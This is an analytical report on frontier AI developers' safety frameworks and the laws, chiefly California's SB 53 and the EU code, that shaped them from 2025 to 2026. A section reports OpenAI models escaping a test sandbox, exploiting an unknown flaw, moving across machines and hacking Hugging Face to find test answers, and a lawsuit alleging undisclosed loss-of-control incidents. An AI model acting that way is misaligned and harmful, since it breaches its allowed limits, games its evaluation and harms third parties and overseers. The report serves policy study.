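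The Seoul commitments gave companies until the next summit, which opened in Paris on February 10, to publish their frameworks. Meta published its framework on February 3, and Microsoft, Amazon, Canada's Cohere and Abu Dhabi's G42 then published theirs by the opening day. xAI released a draft in February, and NVIDIA had a framework by March, which brought METR's count of companies with frameworks to twelve.

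Four more companies had joined the Seoul commitments by then, bringing the total to twenty. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. The Future of Life Institute later credited Zhipu, now called Z.ai, with publishing a framework, but Stelling and colleagues agreed with METR that it had not.

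The pledge also specified what a framework had to contain, so publishing one did not necessarily fulfil it. The Midas Project (2025), a group that tracks AI companies' promises, judged on February 19 that most of the original sixteen, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not met every part of the pledge. xAI did not finish its framework until August, six months late.

The dates fit the summit deadline much better than they fit the threat from California. Meta, which had no framework while SB 1047 could still pass, published one four months after the veto and a week before the summit. By the earlier calculation, a developer that only wanted to forestall legislation would have kept an existing framework after a veto but would not have written a new one. But if the Seoul pledge was partly an attempt to avoid regulation, the threat of 2023 and 2024 was still affecting what developers did after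 it had weakened.

Some of the seven companies may also have been preparing for the EU's rules, but Mistral, the only signatory based in the EU, did not publish a framework, while G42, based in the United Arab Emirates, did. Mistral might have been waiting for the EU to finish the code of practice that would explain the duties. The remaining signatories evidently felt little urgency once the Seoul deadline had passed. METR's list stayed at twelve companies from March to December 2025, even though SB 53 became law in between.

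### What the frameworks contained

METR checked the twelve frameworks for nine elements in March 2025 and again in December, after several companies had revised theirs.

| Element | March 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 9 |
| Security for model weights | 11 | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | 11 | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 8 | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 8 |
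| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | 9 |
| Internal or external oversight | 10 | 12 |
| Plans for updating the framework | 12 | 12 |

By this measure, the frameworks became slightly more complete after the threat of American legislation had faded. In December, METR credited xAI with conditions for halting deployment and NVIDIA with conditions for halting development, neither of which it had found in March. The totals can also hide changes, since the count for the timing of tests stayed at nine only because METR added Meta and dropped xAI.

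METR recorded only whether an element was present, so a company could get credit for a weak promise. Stelling and colleagues graded how specific and firm the promises were, so "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". Their 65 criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the company's decisions. Two researchers made the 780 initial judgments, and two others checked them all.

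| Company | First framework | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Yes | Yes | 34% |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Yes | Yes | 33% |
| G42 | February 2025 | Yes | Yes | 24% |
| Meta | February 2025 | Yes | Yes | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Yes | Yes | 20% |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Yes | Yes | 18% |
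| Amazon | February 2025 | Yes | No | 18% |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | Yes | No | 16% |
| NVIDIA | Early 2025 | No | Yes | 16% |
| Magic | July 2024 | No | Yes | 11% |
| Naver | 2024 | Yes | No | 10% |
| Cohere | February 2025 | No | No | 8% |

The median was 18 percent, and none of the seven newcomers of early 2025 scored above 24 percent. One would expect such low scores from companies doing just enough to meet a deadline. The researchers work at SaferAI, a research organisation that helped write G42's framework, so G42's third place deserves some caution.

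The companies most exposed to American legislation wrote only somewhat better frameworks than the rest. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta, which Stelling and colleagues treat as the frontier leaders, scored 25 percent on average, against 15 percent for the other seven companies. But Anthropic and OpenAI account for most of that gap, since the other three leaders averaged 19 percent, and both published their first frameworks before any American bill required one.

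A company that matched the highest score any company received on each criterion would reach 54 percent overall and 75 percent on governance, where the median was 20 percent. Banks and airlines have had risk officers and internal auditors for decades, so AI developers could adopt similar roles without a scientific breakthrough. Yet seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive risk officer was also zero.

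The technical gaps are harder to blame on a lack of will. The median score was 6 percent for measures against losing control of a model, where research is still at an early stage. Nine companies scored zero on looking for kinds of risk not yet identified. OpenAI's first framework included such a search, but its 2025 revision did not.

### OpenAI's revision of April 2025

On February 7, 2025, OpenAI still described its original rules as current. *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), which OpenAI wrote for the Paris summit, listed persuasion among the risks the company tracked and repeated its original limits on releasing models. OpenAI was already revising the rules, based on a year of testing and expert advice.

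The new version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), followed on April 15. It allows OpenAI to reduce its safeguards if another developer creates or releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. OpenAI summed this up in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) with the words "we may adjust our requirements". It must first confirm that the rival has really done this, and can then lower its safeguards only if it:

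- judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledges the change;
- keeps its own safeguards stronger than the rival's, and shares information to show this.

The reasoning is that once a dangerous capability is freely available elsewhere, OpenAI's safeguards can prevent less harm. Suppose its safeguards stop 99 percent of dangerous requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 80 percent. OpenAI might then accept 90 percent, since most people seeking dangerous help could already get it from the rival. A third company with the same rule could use OpenAI's lower figure to justify reducing its own safeguards. OpenAI's conditions limit this race to the bottom, but OpenAI judges whether it has met them.

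Several other companies had adopted similar provisions. Stelling and colleagues point out that Meta's most serious threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a Meta model might not reach it if a similar model were available elsewhere. Anthropic's May 2025 policy also allowed weaker safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones and Anthropic itself would add little to the risk. The Frontier Model Forum has defended flexibility, arguing that fixed thresholds could put careful developers at a disadvantage.

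Coggins and colleagues concluded that OpenAI's framework allows its chief executive to release models with even more dangerous capabilities, especially if other developers do so. They also found that the framework does not prioritise 21 of the 24 categories in a general catalogue of AI risks. This omission is less serious than it may seem, because OpenAI wrote the framework for catastrophic risks.

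OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, meaning a model's ability to change people's beliefs or behaviour. Under the old rules, OpenAI could not sell a model whose persuasion risk remained high after safeguards. OpenAI argued that persuasion didn't fit its new definition of severe harm, which requires mass casualties or enormous economic damage. It would instead address persuasion by banning political campaigning with its products and investigating influence operations. Those measures might catch much misuse, but they mostly apply after release and don't require OpenAI to hold a model back.

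Some changes made the framework stricter. OpenAI promised reports on how well its safeguards worked, and said it would halt development of models with "Critical" abilities until it had specified adequate protections. But in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic who liked the general direction of the security measures called the standard for "High" models "super vague". It was unclear how much evidence OpenAI would need before considering a safeguard adequate.

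### Late and missing system cards

The companies that signed the White House commitments had promised to publish safety reports on major new models. In the first half of 2025, two of the largest released models without a report:

- **Deep research.** OpenAI had released this research tool to some paying customers by February 7. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) is dated February 25. In it, the company said it had tested the tool before launch.
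- **Gemini 2.5 Pro.** Google made this model available on March 25 but published no system card until mid-April. It called the first release experimental.
- **GPT-4.1.** OpenAI released this model on April 14 without a system card, on the ground that it was not a frontier model. The next day, alongside its new framework, the company promised to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release".

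xAI went further in July, when it released its flagship model, Grok 4, without a system card. Its draft framework had promised to share test results, as Stelling and colleagues note. The Future of Life Institute nevertheless recorded xAI's framework as substantially implemented, because xAI had said so in a survey. In its winter *AI Safety Index* (2025), with evidence up to November 8, the institute judged most companies to be far behind the leaders on basic transparency.

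OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and did not publish its system card until August, while SB 1047 was moving through the legislature. That three-month delay was longer than the one for either deep research or Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the later delays can't simply be attributed to weaker political pressure. The missing cards show how easily a company could delay a voluntary report or decide that a model didn't need one, but they don't show that companies became less careful after the veto.

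### Vaguer wording at xAI and Google DeepMind

Stelling and colleagues compared two versions of each of the frameworks from xAI and Google DeepMind. Both companies had weakened some of their promises without explaining why.

In its February draft, xAI said that outside experts would test its safeguards. In August it said only that it might show some of them unredacted versions of its publications. It had also promised to notify law enforcement "immediately", but now said that it "may" do so. It removed specific capability thresholds from the draft as well. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking ability. METR continued to credit xAI with capability thresholds, so its counts are a poor measure of how strong a promise is.

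Google DeepMind revised its framework in September. One of the old thresholds was the ability to substantially accelerate AI research, for example by doubling the 2020–2024 pace. The new version of that threshold has no figure. The company also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function" and allowed itself to consider how much risk a model would add to the risk from competitors' models. But it added harmful manipulation to the risks the framework covers, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion.

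Vaguer wording doesn't prove that either company became less careful in practice. A company may simplify a document while improving its tests, or remove a threshold because it measured the wrong thing. But the loosening continued. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that, according to expert reviewers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pause pledges.

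### Was the weaker threat the cause?

The record partly fits the theory of forestalling. None of the twelve companies withdrew its framework after the veto, but OpenAI gave itself more room to avoid expensive safeguards. OpenAI announced its revision only 18 days after Trump revoked Biden's order and drew on a year of experience, so work on it probably began before the revocation. It gave four reasons for the update, including more capable models and more frequent releases. None concerned legislation, though a company would have little reason to admit that it had loosened its promises because the threat of legislation had receded.

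The content of OpenAI's changes also doesn't clearly show whether the revocation of Biden's order prompted them. The order had never required tests for persuasion, so revoking it did not remove a legal reason to run them. It had required companies to report any tests of whether a model could copy itself, and in April OpenAI moved self-replication from its tracked risks to a list for further research. OpenAI said it did not yet understand well enough how self-replication would lead to severe harm. But OpenAI continued to track biological weapons and hacking, which the order had also covered.

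OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion fits events in Europe better. Fortune (2025) reported that a draft of the EU's code of practice had also made testing for disinformation risks voluntary rather than mandatory. So when OpenAI dropped persuasion, it had less reason to expect a legal duty to test for it. The compliance framework that OpenAI published in 2026, partly to meet the final EU code, covers "harmful manipulation". This sequence is consistent with legal pressure affecting which risks OpenAI assessed, but the company had given a separate reason for dropping persuasion from its voluntary policy and did not restore it to that policy.

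Competition explains the clause about rivals more directly. On the day Trump revoked Biden's order, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a powerful model that anyone could download. DeepSeek had no safety framework, so OpenAI now had a clear example of a competitor that might one day release a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The Decoder noted that the April revision came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. Since the strong new rival and the less demanding government arrived together, we can't use the timing to separate their effects.

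Changing estimates of risk may explain why OpenAI dropped persuasion, but they do little to explain the clause about rivals. OpenAI wrote in April that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to create severe risks, normally a reason to make safeguards harder to reduce.

The legal threat was growing again when xAI and Google DeepMind made their later changes, so those changes don't fit a simple reversal. The EU's duties had begun in August, and California's legislature passed SB 53 in September. SB 53 may have encouraged vaguer wording, because it allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its own framework, and a promise that says "may" is harder to break than one that says "will". Neither company gave this as a reason. If it did influence them, the prospect of a law weakened their public promises, whatever it did to their conduct.

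## Rules with deadlines: SB 53, the EU code and the frameworks they produced, 2025 to 2026

The European Union's duties for developers of the most powerful models began on August 2, 2025, and California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws that start in 2027. These deadlines made it easier to explain why some safety documents exist, because companies usually name the law they are complying with. It is still hard to tell whether the rules changed how companies handle risk.

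### What the four sets of rules require

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three state laws as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The New York terms come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the Illinois terms from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Rules | Whom they cover | Main duties | Start |
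|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 computing operations | Write a safety framework, report on each model to the EU's AI Office, report serious incidents | Duties August 2, 2025; fines August 2, 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; only those with revenue above $500 million need a framework | Publish and follow a framework, publish a report with each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days | Duties and fines January 1, 2026 |
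| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Publish a framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit | Start of 2027; audits from 2028 |

The AI Act creates the European duties. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to meet them. A company that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it complies. Signatories decide in advance how much risk they will accept and give the AI Office a report on each model before they sell it. For models already on sale in August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million,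 whichever is higher.

California requires every developer above the computing threshold to publish a short report when it releases a new frontier model and to tell the state about critical incidents. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also publish a framework and review it every year. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* lists what the framework has to cover, including protection of unreleased model weights, internal governance, outside assessments and plans for responding to incidents. Every three months, large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, according to the National Law Review.

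CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares state bills with the EU's rules and company frameworks, and notes that governments still disagree on key definitions and scope. For example, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would fall under the EU's rules but not California's.

### How SB 53 enforces a company's own promises

SB 53 only requires developers to disclose whether and how they manage catastrophic risks and sets no particular standard for doing so, according to a California Assembly analysis. It does not specify which tests a developer must run or what results should stop a release. Each developer chooses what to put in its framework, publishes it, and is then legally required to follow it. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* (Public.Law), a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" can owe up to $1 million per violation. The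 same penalty applies if it publishes no framework, fails to report an incident or makes a materially false statement about its risks. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties.

Two companies can therefore behave identically while only one breaks the law. If one promises to test its models every month and the other every six months, and both test every three months, only the first is in violation. This gives a company a reason to promise less than it expects to do. But the law also gives outsiders a fixed text to compare with the company's conduct. Before 2026, outsiders would have had to argue that a broken promise was deception.

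California's $1 million fine is only 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of the smallest company that needs a framework. The vetoed SB 1047 would have allowed a first fine of up to $10 million even for the cheapest model it covered. The EU's maximum fine for a company with $10 billion in revenue would be $300 million. A developer has more to fear from an investigation and the publicity around it than from a single California fine.

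*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger federal rules, points out that the law also provides no systematic way to verify compliance. The state has to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's own suspicions. Illinois's audits will be the first such check under a state law, but they are more than a year away.

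### Frameworks against the deadlines

Five leading developers published or revised a framework between July 2025 and May 2026.

| Date | Company and document | Stage of the law |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Meta, revised framework | EU duties about to begin; SB 53 still a bill |
| August 2025 | xAI, final framework | EU duties just begun; SB 53 still a bill |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind, revised framework | California's legislature passes SB 53 and the governor signs it |
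| December 19, 2025 | Anthropic, compliance framework | 13 days before SB 53 takes effect |
| May 28, 2026 | OpenAI, compliance framework | 147 days after SB 53 takes effect; 66 days before EU fines can begin |

Anthropic's document is the only one whose date is enough to show a legal cause. Meta revised its framework just before the EU's obligations took effect, which looks like early compliance, but it refused to sign the EU's code that same month. xAI was finishing the overdue framework it had promised at Seoul.

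The content of Google DeepMind's revision is stronger evidence of European influence. The EU's code requires signatories to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and "harmful manipulation". Within about two months of Google signing the code, Google DeepMind had added harmful manipulation, under the same unusual name, to a voluntary framework that had not covered it. Google DeepMind had also done its own research on manipulation, so it might have added the category anyway.

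OpenAI was the exception, publishing its compliance framework almost five months after SB 53's deadline and nine weeks before the EU could impose fines. It may have been preparing for the EU's deadline, and it may also have thought that its existing framework already satisfied California.

### OpenAI's first five months under SB 53

In those five months, OpenAI seems to have relied on its Preparedness Framework, the voluntary policy it had revised in April 2025. The best evidence is a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model the company released in early February 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by departing from the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI defended its reading of that policy, and Nolan doesn't mention OpenAI claiming that any other document applied.

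OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach the framework's "High" level for cybersecurity. The framework requires safeguards designed to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI had apparently released the model without those safeguards.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It interpreted the extra safeguards as necessary only for a model that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, based on indirect tests and its internal experts' judgment, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it. The Midas Project countered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing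 tasks autonomously.

OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report that accompanied the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project's hardest argument to answer is that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI could have clarified it before the release. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and justify any material change to its framework, and a company could largely avoid that procedure if it could settle what the framework means in the safety report for the model in question.

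The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so it is unclear whether OpenAI broke the law or whether the state ever examined the question. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought a violation would be especially embarrassing because SB 53 only requires a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice, describe it honestly and follow it, and the company may change the plan.

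The law had some effect on how OpenAI responded to criticism. The company had to defend a specific sentence in its own policy and assert that it was complying with a statute, whereas a year earlier it could have answered that the policy was voluntary. The dispute did not lead OpenAI to withdraw the model or, as far as Nolan reports, to add the disputed safeguards.

### What the law put into OpenAI's text

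OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May and wrote that it had designed the document to meet "the baseline legal requirements" of various laws. It described the document as its framework under SB 53 and a public summary of the one it maintains under the EU's code. Much of the content can be traced to SB 53, the EU's code or OpenAI's older policy.

| Part of OpenAI's compliance framework | Likely origin |
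|---|---|
| Severe harm means more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident | SB 53 |
| Risks from models used inside the company that get around oversight | SB 53 |
| Material changes published with reasons within 30 days | SB 53 |
| Harmful manipulation as one of four risk categories | EU code |
| A decision every six months on whether to update reports on its most capable models | EU code |
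| Oversight by the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary | EU rules |
| Levels of dangerous ability in biology and hacking | Preparedness Framework |

The first and last rows of the table show that OpenAI's legal definition of severe harm has a dollar threshold more than a hundred times lower than the one in its voluntary policy, but the capability levels at which it considers a model dangerous stayed the same. In biology, the middle tier of the compliance framework is the old "High" threshold, meaningful help to a novice. The top two tiers for hacking also match the older policy. The definition now covers a model that could help someone kill 60 people but not thousands, but the framework has no new threshold designed to catch such a model.

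If OpenAI had become less tolerant of risk because of the statute, we would expect at least one threshold to change. OpenAI could reasonably reply that its thresholds are based on what a model can do, and that the same capability could help a novice with a biological weapon kill 50 people or 5,000.

The section on harmful manipulation is even thinner. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its voluntary policy in April 2025, and the EU's code made it deal with the subject again. It called its approach "exploratory" and set no tiers for manipulation, though it did for biology, hacking and loss of control. It estimated the probability and severity of harm for those three but was still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation. OpenAI argued, much as it had when it dropped persuasion a year earlier, that monitoring after release is often a better way to deal with influence operations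 than testing before release. There is little sign in the document that the law restored OpenAI's earlier practice of rating every model on persuasion before release.

OpenAI also called most of its tiers for loss of control exploratory, except those for AI that improves itself. The problem here is partly scientific, because no established way exists to measure how well a model can evade human control.

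### One document for the law and one for the company

Anthropic and OpenAI now each have two frameworks. Anthropic announced in December 2025 that its Frontier Compliance Framework would cover SB 53 and other legal requirements, while its Responsible Scaling Policy would "remain our voluntary safety policy". The voluntary policy describes what the company thinks best practice should be, even where that goes beyond or differs from the law. OpenAI made a similar distinction. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation for managing its most serious risks and said the new document applies parts of it to specific legal duties.

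This split matters because SB 53's penalty applies to the framework a company publishes under the law. If the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex had arisen in June 2026 instead of February, The Midas Project would have had to find the broken promise in OpenAI's compliance framework, which commits the company only to "appropriate" safeguards and to withholding a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels. The more specific rule about high cyber risk is in the voluntary policy. OpenAI said the two documents together set out its practices, so the state might argue that both count, but that would be a harder case.

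SB 53 partly covers voluntary promises. It bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A company could therefore owe a penalty for advertising a voluntary safeguard it had never built, but it would not owe one for openly deleting the promise.

There is a good argument for having two documents. With only one, every ambitious promise would carry a risk of fines, and lawyers would advise the company to cut it. A separate voluntary policy lets developers try ideas they aren't sure they can carry out. The drawback is that the public mostly hears about this more ambitious policy, while the state can enforce only the cautious legal document. Developers can revise both, but must give reasons for changing the legal one.

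When Anthropic published its compliance framework, it argued that SB 53 would stop developers from quietly abandoning transparency practices as competition grew. Two months later, it openly loosened its own voluntary policy. SB 53 kept in place the practices it requires, such as publishing a framework and reporting on new models, but it had never covered the most demanding promises.

### Grades for the frameworks

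The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index allows a comparison between companies that the new laws clearly cover and others. The institute assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven experts gave each company a letter grade in every area they reviewed, using a fixed standard instead of ranking the companies. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the grades.

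For safety frameworks, the institute took its four indicators from SaferAI, the research organisation behind the 2025 study by Stelling and colleagues.

| Company | Grade for frameworks | First published framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | September 2023 |
| OpenAI | C+ | December 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | C | May 2024 |
| Meta | C- | February 2025 |
| xAI | D | February 2025 (draft) |
| Z.ai | D- | None |
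| Alibaba Cloud | D- | None |
| DeepSeek | F | None |
| Mistral | F | None |

On the institute's scale, where a C is worth 2 points and a D is worth 1, the five American companies average about 1.9 and the other four about 0.35. Neither exposure to SB 53 nor the EU's duties can be the main cause of this gap, because it is older than both. All five American companies had published at least a draft framework by February 2025, before the EU's duties began and seven months before SB 53 became law. Three of them had done so before anyone introduced the bill.

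The rules may have influenced later revisions of developers' safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. It also concluded that these frameworks have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack measurable thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules on who decides. For example, reviewers noted that Google DeepMind has no audit mechanism and that xAI names no decision-making authority.

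The deadlines seem to have affected the length and coverage of the documents more than how tightly they bind developers. SB 53 was unlikely to make them more binding, since it requires a developer to describe its governance but not to give anyone the power to stop a release. The wide spread in grades among companies under the same law also suggests this. Anthropic and xAI both have to publish a framework, but Anthropic earned a B- and xAI a D.

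The five companies also rank in almost the same order as in the study by Stelling and colleagues, with only Google DeepMind and Meta trading places. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the institute used both SaferAI's indicators and its evidence. The panel also had little time to consider the newest document, the compliance framework that OpenAI published six days before the institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3.

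The index also reflects a point of view. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, and one of its reviewers, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, whose general counsel had criticised OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex. Each grade averages several reviewers' scores, which limits any one person's influence, but a panel less concerned about catastrophic risk might have graded more generously.

### Mistral and the Chinese developers

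Mistral, based in Paris, fits the exposure test worst. It is the leading developer in the region with the strictest rules and signed both the Seoul commitments and the EU's code, but it received the lowest overall score of the nine companies. The Future of Life Institute found no published safety framework and criticised Mistral's leaders for playing down, and sometimes dismissing, the risks of frontier AI.

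Mistral could still be complying with European law. Signatories of the code give their frameworks to the AI Office and have to publish a summary only where it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. OpenAI chose to publish one. Mistral may have given the regulator a document that outsiders can't see, or may not have had a model that the EU treats as posing systemic risk. A law that relies on reports to a regulator can affect a company without producing anything for an index to grade, so outsiders can't tell from the public record whether the law affected Mistral.

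The Chinese developers raise a similar problem. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek operate under binding national laws, local rules and technical standards. The institute summarised these for its reviewers so that they would not judge the companies only by Western habits of public self-regulation. The reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud some credit for having dedicated safety teams, but the institute attributed all three companies' ratings largely to Chinese regulation rather than to their own leadership on safety. One criticism was that simply deferring to government guidance on the most extreme risks amounts to "complete passivity".

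Chinese companies also faced legal pressure, so they can't show how developers behave without it. It is unclear how far SB 53 applies to them. That depends on how much computing power they used in training, which companies rarely disclose, and on whether California could enforce a penalty against a company with few assets in the state. The comparison still suggests that publishing a safety framework is one particular response to regulation, common where officials have asked for public promises and rare where companies answer mainly to a regulator.

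### An attack that SB 53 did not cover

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from doing so. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated network whose only outside connection was a service that fetched software. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face because they reasoned that it might store the answers to the test.

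SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report its models' escape. The law's definition of a critical safety incident, set out in Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025), mostly covers death, injury or the harm from a catastrophe, none of which occurred. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, even if nobody is hurt, but only "outside of testing", and OpenAI's models were in a test when they escaped. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the state considered the incident below the reporting threshold.

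Wiener told KQED that he still thought the law was strong but that more work remained. By September, according to Pho, he was arguing that Newsom should have signed the broader bill he vetoed in 2024.

A developer's duty to follow its own framework is separate from its duty to report. OpenAI's compliance framework, published less than two months before the attack, said that the company ran models in isolated environments with restricted outside connections by default and monitored those environments continuously. A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI did not do this well enough in July. OpenAI could answer that the controls existed and that describing a control does not guarantee it will never fail. That answer is stronger when the framework's wording is more general.

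### The state sues under older laws

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30. His office said it was also monitoring whether the wider industry was complying with California law (California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). On November 16 he sued. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, missed signs that they had escaped, and misled the public about its safety practices. The state also says that about 700 AI agents took part in the attack, and that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026)). No court has ruled on these claims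 yet.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws on its title page, not SB 53. Both laws are far older than modern AI, and they allow the state to seek more than fines. The state wants court orders that would make OpenAI stop the alleged practices and remove the danger, whereas SB 53's penalty clause provides only for money. Fines under the unfair competition law are $2,500 per violation for each of two defendants, which would total $400,000 if a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents. The total would be much larger if the court instead counted the people whom OpenAI misled.

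The lawsuit probably matters more than SB 53's penalty to a developer deciding how carefully to run its tests. It also makes the effect of AI legislation harder to isolate, because general laws that already applied to OpenAI now put pressure on the same conduct. But OpenAI had begun to change that conduct before the state sued. Xinhua reports that in August the company described stronger isolation for its tests, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. The attack is the simplest explanation for those measures.

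That month, OpenAI also asked California to extend SB 53, a law it had lobbied against a year before. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the company wanted the law to require stronger cybersecurity and monitoring of new models during training and testing. OpenAI said its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said such a rule would burden smaller rivals more, though he thought it might be needed anyway. A company that has already adopted a safeguard has good reason to want its competitors to adopt it too, and in this case the law would follow a change in conduct rather than cause it.

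### What California still has to decide

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in November 2026, is the most detailed study so far of how to put SB 53 into practice. It describes the law as a way to gather evidence. Companies know most about the risks, so the state trusts them to design their own protections and disclose their reasoning, while public bodies check their claims. The paper describes SB 53 as a critical first step and says more should follow.

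Much of the checking does not exist yet. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list several basic choices California is still making, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. They conclude that the state needs more capacity to evaluate models and must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. It will also have to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, which could make capabilities grow very quickly.

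Of these choices, the level of detail may matter most to the value of a company's promises. If the state accepts a framework that commits a developer to "appropriate" measures, there will be few breaches to find. If it insists on specific tests and conditions, a developer will have to keep more of its promises or change them publicly. Some of the people who worked on the Carnegie study can now influence how much detail is required. One has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Another has moved to Anthropic, and an adviser to the project has moved to OpenAI.

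Some of SB 53's provisions take effect only on January 1, 2027, as the National Law Review notes. From that date, the Office of Emergency Services has to publish a yearly summary of the critical incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies. Unless legislators change the definition of a critical incident, developers will not have to report an escape during testing like the one in July.

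## How developers shaped and resisted the laws, 2025 to 2026

In July 2025, California's SB 53 required a developer to report any loss of control over a model that damaged property. The version Governor Newsom signed in September covers loss of control only when it causes death or injury. Legislators made this change and a dozen others to address opponents' concerns. Under the July version, OpenAI might have had to report the attack its models carried out on Hugging Face a year later.

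### How SB 53 became milder

The bill was still getting stricter in July, when the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) added yearly outside audits starting in 2030 and filled in the penalties that the July 8 text had left blank. By September, the bill no longer included the audits. The table draws on the committee's analysis for a September 11 hearing.

| Provision | Summer 2025 | September 2025 |
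|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Risk assessments of models used inside the company | Published | Confidential summaries sent to the state |
| Annual revenue that triggers the full duties | $100 million | $500 million |
| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable only if it causes death or injury |
| Changes to which developers the law covers | Attorney general could make them by regulation | A state department can only recommend them |
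| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | No |
| Casualties that make a risk "catastrophic" | More than 100 | More than 50 |

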